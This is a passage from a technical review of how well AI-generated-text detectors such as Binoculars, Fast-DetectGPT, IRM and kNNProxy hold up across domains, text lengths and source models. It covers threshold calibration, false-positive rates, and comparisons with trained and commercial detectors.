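Zero-shot scores can shift much more when the human texts differ more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, chose one log-likelihood threshold to flag 5% of a mixture of Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews, all cut to 50 tokens. It flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news. Other scores may shift less. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, set a 5% threshold on one benchmark for CPD, a zero-shot detector that compares each word's probability with and without the earlier context. The threshold flagged at most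 6.95% of the human texts in their three test sets, two of which came from other benchmarks.

### Measuring stability

Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) argue in *Beyond Easy Wins* that because detectors in real use need a threshold set in advance, benchmarks should measure stability as well as accuracy. Their benchmark, SHIELD, contains human texts in seven styles, including news, Reddit answers and scientific abstracts, and paraphrases of those texts by seven small open models. For each combination compared, they find the threshold that maximises the catch rate minus the false-positive rate. The stability score depends on how much the false-positive rates at these thresholds vary.

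On Mistral's paraphrases, Binoculars had a slightly higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT (0.906 against 0.892). But judging by the detectors' stability scores, its false-positive rate varied more between styles, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points against 7. On Reddit, Binoculars had the highest AUROC of seven detectors but came last on a measure combining accuracy at low false-positive rates with stability.

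Ayoobi and colleagues choose a new threshold for each comparison, however, so SHIELD's score does not measure stability at a fixed threshold. In the worked example, the best threshold by their rule is always halfway between the human and machine means. If both means shift by 1.5, the threshold shifts with them and still flags 6.7% of human texts. The detector would get a perfect stability score even though a fixed threshold of 2.33 could flag between almost none and 20% of human texts. SHIELD shows that the overlap between human and machine scores varies across settings, but testing fixed thresholds would require setting them on one kind of text and applying them unchanged to the rest.

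### Why short texts suffer most

Text length can also make a threshold fail, even when the source model and domain stay the same. Suppose each token of a machine text scores δ higher than a human token on average, the score of a single token has standard deviation σ, and the tokens are independent. An average over L tokens then has a standard deviation of σ/√L, so the distance between human and machine texts, in standard deviations, is:

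separation = δ√L / σ

A text a quarter as long has half the separation. If the means do not change with length, the share of human texts above an old threshold is:

share flagged = 1 − Φ(z√(L/L₀))

L₀ is the length at which the user set the threshold, and z is 2.33 if the threshold flagged 1% of human texts of that length. The table applies both formulas to a detector that separates human from AI texts of 400 tokens by three standard deviations. The last column assumes the user keeps the threshold set at 400 tokens.

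| Tokens | Separation | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% FPR | Human texts flagged at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% | 12% |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 6% | 28% |

The last column applies to scores that average over tokens, as Binoculars does. Fast-DetectGPT's scores have about the same spread at every length, so if human texts average a score of 0, its old threshold still flags about 1% of short human texts but misses most short machine texts. Keeping the same threshold for short texts can cause false accusations with Binoculars and missed machine texts with Fast-DetectGPT.

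Janga and Zhan tested this on texts cut to between 10 and 200 tokens, using two small chat models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, to generate the machine text. For Binoculars, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens flagged 17% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29% at 10. For log-likelihood under GPT-2, the corresponding threshold flagged only 1% at 10 tokens. The model predicts the opening words of any passage poorly, whoever wrote them, because they have little context. The average log-likelihood of human passages therefore fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, which put them further below the threshold.

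Choosing a new threshold for each length brought the average false-positive rate back to 5% for every detector, but short machine texts remained hard to recognise. Binoculars caught 11% of them at ten tokens, 22% at 50, 29% at 100 and 59% at 200. Log-likelihood caught 4% at ten tokens and 36% at 200, and Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. They propose that a detector should return no verdict at lengths where its catch rate is too low. With a minimum catch rate of 80%, no detector would have returned a verdict in their tests.

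### Where token scores are not independent

If the scores are treated as normal with equal spreads, the separation for Binoculars grew about fivefold between ten and 200 tokens, close to the factor of 4.5 that the square-root rule predicts. The rule is only approximate because the tokens of a text are not independent. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, and the degree of similarity varies by domain. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* reports that this similarity is considerably lower in the BBC news collection XSum than in scientific abstracts, creative writing and reviews. The paper's method learns from the similarity between neighbours, and most of its failures in new domains occurred when it was trained on XSum and then scored these other kinds of text.

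When neighbouring tokens have similar scores, a text contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. If each token's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, 200 tokens provide about as much evidence as 108 independent ones. Separation still grows with the square root of length, but it is smaller at a given length than it would be if the tokens were independent.

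Differences between whole texts matter more for long documents because adding tokens does not average them away. Some writers are more predictable than others throughout, and some topics contain more rare names. In the 400-token example, the gap between the means is 0.15 per token if σ is 1. If the underlying averages of individual texts also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the separation at 400 tokens falls from 3 to 2.1, and it cannot exceed 3 at any length.

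Janga and Zhan's measurements fit this pattern. Between ten and 200 tokens, the standard deviation of human log-likelihood scores shrank from 1.37 to 0.42, a factor of 3.3 instead of the 4.5 that square-root scaling would give. Pooling three kinds of human text probably contributed to the remaining spread. Mitchell and colleagues found that longer passages did not consistently improve DetectGPT's detection, since the effect depended on the dataset and the source model.

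### What recalibration can repair

To recalibrate a detector, the user sets the threshold again using human texts of the kind the detector will be used on, preferably of similar length. This requires no machine texts and no knowledge of the source model. In the worked example, recalibration would move the threshold to 0.83 when both means fall and to 3.83 when both rise. The catch rate would return to 75% in both cases.

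Setting a strict threshold requires many human texts of the kind being checked. Janga and Zhan use conformal calibration, which compares a new text's score with the ranked scores of a collection of human texts and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. This method needs at least 99 human texts to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. In simulations with 100 texts, the actual rate was usually between 0.02% and 3.7%, depending on which texts the collection included. With 1,000 texts, the range narrowed to between 0.5% and 1.8%.

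Even then, the chosen rate applies only to the collection as a whole. Suppose a school calibrates on 1,000 essays, 100 of them by students writing in a second language. A threshold that flags ten essays meets the 1% target even if all ten are by second-language writers. Those writers would face a false-positive rate of 10%. To protect a group, the school would have to calibrate on that group's writing or at least check the group's false-positive rate separately.

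The texts must also be human-written, which is hard to guarantee for recent ones. If 20 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written and had the highest scores, a threshold that flagged the top ten would fall in the middle of those 20 and miss about half of similar machine texts. Essays from before chatbots became common avoid this problem, but their topics and style may differ from current work.

Changing the threshold can't fix a detector that ranks human and machine texts poorly. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, each with five pairs of scoring models, on social media posts about disasters, most of them only a sentence or two long. They included each human post both in its original form and in a version lightly proofread by a language model. A Qwen model fine-tuned to write such posts produced the machine versions from facts extracted from the originals,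 and half of these had a short emotional phrase added. Zhou and Zhan set the thresholds on posts about other disasters, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

The thresholds flagged only 1.4% to 3.3% of the human posts, but they also caught only 1.5% to 3.3% of the machine posts, because the AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.52. With Qwen models as scorers, a more lenient threshold let Fast-DetectGPT catch 84% of the machine posts, but it also flagged 88% of the human ones. Detection was difficult because the posts were short and because the generator had learned to imitate this kind of post. For 7% of the original posts, the machine version without an emotional phrase was identical to the proofread version. Nakajima and Mizuno caught few rewritten *PNAS* abstracts for a similar reason, even though their threshold came from the same journal.

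Recalibrating on human text also cannot remove differences between source models. In Janga and Zhan's tests at 200 tokens, the same log-likelihood threshold flagged 61% of Llama's texts and 12% of Mistral's. Tang and colleagues, using Falcon-7B as the scorer, found a larger contrast between two open OpenAI models. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.78 on texts by GPT-OSS-120B and 0.03 on texts by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Recalibration would give the same threshold for both, and at any useful false-positive rate that threshold would miss nearly all of the smaller model's texts.

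## Attempts to repair the scores, and how trained detectors compare

When a detector ranks human and machine texts in the wrong order, only a different score can help. Researchers have tried making the scoring model more like the generating model, changing how much each token counts, and measuring how surprise varies within a text. Some repairs need example texts from a suspected generating model or domain, which gives up part of the zero-shot advantage. Many have also had few tests on models and domains not used to design them.

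### Moving the scorer towards the source

The simplest way to reduce KL(S‖Q) for text by chat models is to score it with a chat model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, tried this on DetectRL, whose machine texts come from four older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM-2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B. They averaged each detector's AUROC and F1 results, as percentages, over all the benchmark's tasks. Replacing the base version of a small Llama 3.2 model with its instruction-tuned version raised log-likelihood's average from 66.4 to 77.5. The same change with a Gemma 2 model raised it from 65.7 to 72.5. The chat version probably also predicts human prose less well, which would further widen the gap between the scores of human and machine text. Fast-DetectGPT gained 4.5 points with Gemma but lost 4.0 with Llama, so the change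 does not help every score.

*kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method that uses examples of machine text to adjust the scorer's predictions without retraining the scorer. "kNN" stands for k nearest neighbours.

1. Collect text by a chat model. For every position, store the scoring model's internal representation of the context, together with the token that came next.
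2. At each position of a suspicious text, find the stored contexts most similar to the current one.
3. Turn the tokens that followed those contexts into probabilities N, giving closer matches more weight.
4. Mix N with the scoring model's own probabilities, and compute Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars from the result.

The mixture for each token v is:

Q′(v) = λ Q(v) + (1 − λ) N(v)

In the tea example, Q gives "cup", "pot" and "mug" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and ranks the source that prefers "pot" as more human than the human writers. If "pot" followed eight of the ten nearest stored contexts, and "cup" and "mug" followed one each, an equal mixture of Q and these frequencies would give "cup" 0.4, "pot" 0.5 and "mug" 0.1. The source's average surprise would fall from 1.43 to 0.90 nats, while the human writers' would stay at about 1.1, so the source would correctly rank as less human.

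Wong and colleagues give a real example of this. With Falcon-7B as the scorer, a human answer about health care in Kenya had an average log-likelihood of −2.66 and GPT-4's answer had −2.71, so the human text looked slightly more machine-like. With retrieval, the figures were −3.35 and −2.99, so GPT-4's answer looked more machine-like.

The main test used text by eight closed models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a store built from GPT-4's replies to users. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.954, and Binoculars' rose from 0.974 to 0.990. Fast-DetectGPT improved most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 0.81 to 0.95, so the store does not have to come from the model being detected. Wong and colleagues contrast this with two earlier methods. DALD, which fine-tunes the scorer on a stronger model's output, raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC to 0.923 but lowered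 Binoculars' to 0.866. Glimpse uses the top token probabilities that a commercial service returns, but OpenAI no longer returns them for GPT-4.

Retrieval accounts for only part of the improvement. The improved Fast-DetectGPT also used Falcon models, whereas the original used GPT-J and GPT-Neo. In a comparison that kept GPT-Neo, apparently with Fast-DetectGPT's formula, the average over five of the sources was 0.941 with retrieval, against 0.906 for the original detector. The method also raises very low token scores to a set minimum. In another set of experiments, retrieval raised the AUROC from 0.810 to 0.911, and adding the minimum raised it to 0.943.

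The store also needs to be large, since cutting it from six million entries to 10,000 lowered the AUROC from 0.943 to 0.879. The source of the stored text matters too. On Claude 3 Opus, a store of GPT-4 text worked better than even a store of text by an older Claude model, with an AUROC of 0.975 compared with 0.937.

On DetectRL, Binoculars with retrieval reached an AUROC of 0.999, but the store held the benchmark's own training texts, which came from the same models and domains as the test texts. Tests that left models or domains out of the store are more informative. In those tests, retrieval raised the average F1 of Binoculars from 0.74 to 0.91 on new models and from 0.77 to 0.91 on new domains. Text from Claude Instant remained difficult to detect, with an F1 of 0.68 to 0.76 depending on which model's text filled the store, though Binoculars alone scored at most 0.40.

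Wong and colleagues also built a version with one store per domain and a router that sends each text to the store with the most similar sentences. When the text's domain had a store, the router chose it more than 97% of the time. For domains without one, the router used the closest substitute, and the average F1 was 0.911, compared with 0.909 without routing. kNNProxy's advantage therefore comes from having any chat-model text, as with DivScore's training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, more than from matching the domain.

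### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Liu and colleagues' main proposal, called IRM for "implicit reward model", needs no example texts. It adds up how much more probable each token is under a chat model than under the base model it came from:

IRM = Σᵢ log [Q_chat(xᵢ | cᵢ) / Q_base(xᵢ | cᵢ)]

A high score indicates machine text. The name comes from the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training rewards some responses while keeping the chat model close to the base model, and for a text y with reward r(y), the ideal result is:

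Q_chat(y) ∝ Q_base(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the chat model close to its base model. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities gives the reward, apart from a scale factor and a constant that is the same for every text. IRM therefore measures how strongly post-training favoured the kind of text being scored. It can detect text from other companies' models only if their post-training favoured similar text.

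The cross-entropy derivation shows how this differs from likelihood. For text from a source S, the average contribution of a token is:

mean contribution = KL(S‖Q_base) − KL(S‖Q_chat)

The source's entropy cancels out for both machine and human text. IRM therefore depends on whether the writer's choices are closer to the chat model's or the base model's, not on machine text being more predictable than human text.

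In the tea example, suppose post-training changes the scorer's probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The source that prefers "pot" then averages +0.46 and the human writers average −1.01, so the source correctly scores higher. But if post-training had strengthened "cup" instead, changing the probabilities to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the source would average −0.75 and the human writers −0.47, which is the wrong order. The repair works only when the scorer and the source changed in similar directions.

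The results on DetectRL depended heavily on the pair of models.

| Chat and base pair | IRM, average over the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 91.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 83.7 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 82.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 69.7 |

With the same small Llama pair, Binoculars averaged 87.7, four points below IRM. With the Gemma 2 pair, it averaged 77.8, slightly above IRM. The choice of pair mattered more than the choice between the two formulas, and the method provides no way to tell beforehand which pair will work. Liu and colleagues suggest that a pair related to the generating model has an advantage, and the small Llama pair had an AUROC of 0.99 on text by Llama 2 70B.

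IRM's lead over Binoculars in the EchoPrompt tests supports the method beyond this benchmark.

IRM's thresholds also transferred fairly well. Its F1 fell from 93.8 to 90.2 with thresholds from other domains, and from 92.1 to 90.7 with thresholds from other source models. Thresholds from texts of a different length did more harm, leaving F1 at about 83, because IRM is a sum and its best threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of words. Dividing the score by the length, as EchoPrompt does, should fix most of this.

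### Changing how much each token counts

A single very improbable token can outweigh many ordinary ones in a text's average score. Suppose 99 tokens average 2.0 nats of surprise and the hundredth, a rare name, has 16. The average is then 2.14. Clipping, which caps each token's score before averaging, lowers it to 2.06 if the cap is 7.5 nats. AdaDetectGPT instead learns how to transform token scores from training texts. The learned transformation can capture more than a fixed cap, but it may suit those texts better than texts from a new source or domain.

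Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, developed clipping for machine text that people have partly edited or replaced. They tested it on Wikipedia, news and story paragraphs, with machine text from three recent base models. The table shows the share of machine texts caught at a 5% false-positive rate, before and after clipping. "Entropy gap" is surprise minus entropy, the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT with its sign reversed.

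| Score | Unaltered text | Text with 20% replaced by human passages |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 63% to 60% | 9% to 17% |
| LRR | 71% to 68% | 22% to 49% |
| Entropy gap | 92% to 88% | 62% to 85% |
| Binoculars | 92% to 93% | 59% to 86% |

Clipping helped all seven tested scores on the mixed text but made five of them worse on unaltered text. People use very surprising words more often than language models do, so clipping discards some valid evidence.

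Wong and colleagues, by contrast, found that their floor helped on ordinary machine text. The results probably differ because of which model did the scoring. For all scores except Binoculars, Li and colleagues let the source model score its own text, so few extreme values came from a mismatch between scorer and source. In the kNNProxy tests, a different model scored the text and gave some of the source's normal words very low probabilities. However, raising the floor from −7.5 to −5 lost most of the gain.

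Li and colleagues also tested clipping on RAID texts with small edits. It helped the rank score most because odd tokens distort that score more than the others. When edits affected up to 5% of the tokens, clipping raised the catch rate by 25 percentage points for the rank score, but by only 0.3 for log-likelihood and 0.2 for Binoculars.

They chose the floors using labelled human and machine texts from the same benchmark, with separate floors for different amounts of editing. They did not hold out source models or domains, so the results give little reason to expect clipping to repair the scores when either changes.

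### Measuring how surprise varies

Two texts can have the same average surprise even if one is moderately predictable throughout and the other alternates between obvious and unexpected words. The toy writers show why measuring this variation might help when the average fails. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each writer's surprise under Q.

| Writer | Average surprise | Standard deviation |
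|---|---|---|
| Source sharper than Q | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Source identical to Q | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Source that prefers "pot" | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Human writers | 1.12 | 0.80 |

The source that prefers "pot" has a higher average than the human writers but a lower standard deviation, because it makes the same slightly unusual choice most of the time. All three sources vary less than the human writers, but this is not guaranteed. A source that chose "cup" and "mug" equally often would have a standard deviation of 0.97.

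Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, built a detector called DivEye from nine such measurements. Four describe the distribution of surprise: its mean, variance, asymmetry and tendency to extreme values. Two describe the change in surprise from one token to the next, and three describe how that change varies. The average change between neighbouring tokens, one of the nine, adds almost nothing. It equals the last token's surprise minus the first's, divided by the number of steps, so it approaches zero in any long text.

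DivEye is only partly zero-shot. Its measurements come from an unmodified GPT-2, but Basani and Chen then trained a classifier on them using labelled human and machine texts. They tested it on MAGE, a collection covering ten domains and 27 source models, by withholding some models and domains from the training texts.

| Test on MAGE | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC, Binoculars | AUROC, DivEye | Human texts DivEye flagged |
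|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and models | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 26% |
| New model (BLOOM-7B) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 25% |
| New domain (stories) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 5% |
| New domains and models | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 30% |

DivEye performed almost as well on the new model and did better on stories than on the familiar mixture, so what it learned was not specific to its training texts. Its false-positive rates were still too high to justify accusing anyone of using AI. The comparison also favours DivEye because Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were not trained on MAGE. When both the domains and the models were new, BiScope, which also trains a classifier on a language model's outputs, did better than DivEye, with an AUROC of 0.92.

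In *When AI Settles Down*, Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026) use variation in surprise to detect machine text without training a classifier. They analysed more than 120,000 texts from EvoBench and MAGE and found that surprise fluctuates less towards the end of a text, especially in machine text. On EvoBench, the average jump in surprise between neighbouring tokens fell by 10% from the first half to the second in human texts and by 27% in machine texts. They think this happens because a model's predictions become more certain as context accumulates, while people keep introducing unexpected words.

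Their score uses only the second half of the text. It adds the standard deviation of the jumps in surprise between neighbouring tokens to the average standard deviation of surprise within a moving window of 20 tokens, then reverses the sign so that steadier text scores higher. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model as scorer, it averaged an AUROC of 0.834 on EvoBench, compared with 0.799 for Fast-DetectGPT. Its advantage was largest on GPT-4o (0.85 compared with 0.75), but Fast-DetectGPT was slightly better on Llama 3. Adding the two scores together raised the average to 0.854, which suggests that they capture partly different evidence.

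On MAGE, the new score averaged 0.716, Fast-DetectGPT 0.697 and the combination 0.752. As in the toy example, plain log-likelihood ranked the OPT models' text in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.31, while the variation score had 0.72. But the variation score failed on FLAN-T5, with an AUROC of 0.35, where Fast-DetectGPT had 0.76. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to FLAN-T5's short outputs, which leave few tokens in the second half. On EvoBench too, most results below 0.70 came from texts of fewer than 100 tokens.

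It is less certain that detection works better on the end of a text. On EvoBench, the second half alone gave 0.834, the whole text 0.770 and the first half 0.636. But many of EvoBench's machine texts begin with a human-written opening, which would make the first half look more human, whatever the model, if it remained in the scored text. On MAGE, the figures were much closer, at 0.716, 0.705 and 0.680. Sun and colleagues also discovered the pattern on the same two benchmarks they used for these results, so a test on other texts would be stronger evidence.

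They included DivEye in their comparison as a zero-shot method, and it scored only 0.744 on EvoBench and 0.696 on MAGE. If they used its measurements without the trained classifier, that would explain much of the difference from Basani and Chen's results and suggest that a large part of DivEye's accuracy comes from the training.

### Trained detectors under the same changes

If likelihood were the only problem, classifiers that learn directly from labelled texts should cope better with new models and domains. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* with a plain RoBERTa fine-tuned on each benchmark's training texts. On text like its training data, it generally matched or beat the specialised detectors that four benchmarks had introduced or recommended. For example, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, it caught all of the peer reviews written by GPT-4o,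 while the benchmark's own detector, Anchor, caught 64%.

They then trained on one benchmark and tested on another. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains student theses and abstracts, and MAGE and MIRAGE each mix several domains. The table shows the share of machine-written texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
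|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3% | 34% | 26% |
| MAGE | 53% | 80% | 4% | 24% |
| FAID | 83% | 4% | 92% | 38% |
| MIRAGE | 89% | 12% | 4% | 78% |

These losses combine changes of model, domain and prompt. To isolate the effect of domain, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The average AUROC was 0.93, but the classifier caught only 59% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. It did worst on news, where it caught 27%.

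The classifier's raw predictions were much worse than one would expect from its AUROC. It gave 60% of the human texts from new domains at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. Nearly all of its probabilities (99.4%) were below 5% or above 95%, but only 69% of those confident predictions were correct. The CNN-trained classifiers of Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues made a milder form of the same error on BBC articles.

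Much of this is a threshold problem, since an AUROC of 0.93 means the classifier still usually ranked machine texts above human ones within each new domain. It ranked them better than the zero-shot detectors did. On MAGE's stories, which it had not seen in training, its AUROC was 0.97, against 0.74 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.80 for Binoculars in Basani and Chen's tests. Training therefore improved the ranking, but the classifier's probabilities are unreliable in a new domain.

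Shen and colleagues also adapted the classifier with ten labelled texts of each kind from the new domain, starting from a version they had trained to adapt quickly. The average catch rate rose from 59% to 63%, and to 69% when they combined the adapted and original classifiers. On another collection, using five or fifty examples instead of ten made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come mainly from that earlier training.

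In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) separated changes of model from changes of dataset more clearly. They used two collections of questions with both human and machine answers. The machine answers in HC3 are by ChatGPT and span five domains, while those in ELI5 are by Mistral-7B and respond to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. They matched the lengths of human and machine answers so that classifiers could not rely on length.

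| Detector | AUROC, trained and tested on HC3 | AUROC, trained on HC3, tested on ELI5 | AUROC, trained on ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| Random forest on 22 simple text features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 XL, no training | 0.892 | 0.931 | 0.892 |

Perplexity did worse than the trained detectors on familiar text, but it had no training data to overfit. Its AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.93 on both HC3 and ELI5 across five GPT-2 and GPT-Neo scorers. Under the smallest GPT-2, human answers had a median perplexity of 44 on HC3 and 40 on ELI5, so even a fixed threshold might have transferred reasonably well. However, Mistral-7B generated its answers at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, settings that make perplexity-based detection easier.

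DeBERTa made the same kind of error as the RoBERTa classifier of Shen and colleagues. After training on HC3, it gave human answers in ELI5 an average probability of 85% of being machine-written, and its accuracy was only 57% despite an AUROC of 0.88. The classifier may have learned peculiarities of how HC3's compilers collected or formatted the answers. Unfamiliar subject matter is an unlikely explanation, because 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5.

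Changing only the source model did much less harm. RoBERTa, trained only on ChatGPT's answers, had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.993 on HC3 questions answered by five open models. These models had at most 13 billion parameters and are now old, so the result does not contradict the sudden failures that Nakajima and Mizuno found with GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. Retraining on the new version's text could repair those failures.

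### Commercial detectors

Commercial detectors can do much better than these research classifiers. Researchers at the University of Chicago (2025) found very low error rates for the best of those they tested. But Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2026 that detectors missed AI-written text more often when models imitated a particular author's style.

Pangram showed a similar imbalance on the *PNAS* abstracts. It almost never flagged human-written text as AI-written, but it missed many abstracts from some source models. A positive result from such a detector is therefore much stronger evidence of AI authorship than one from a zero-shot score, but a negative result is weak evidence of human authorship when the text's source and prompt are unknown.
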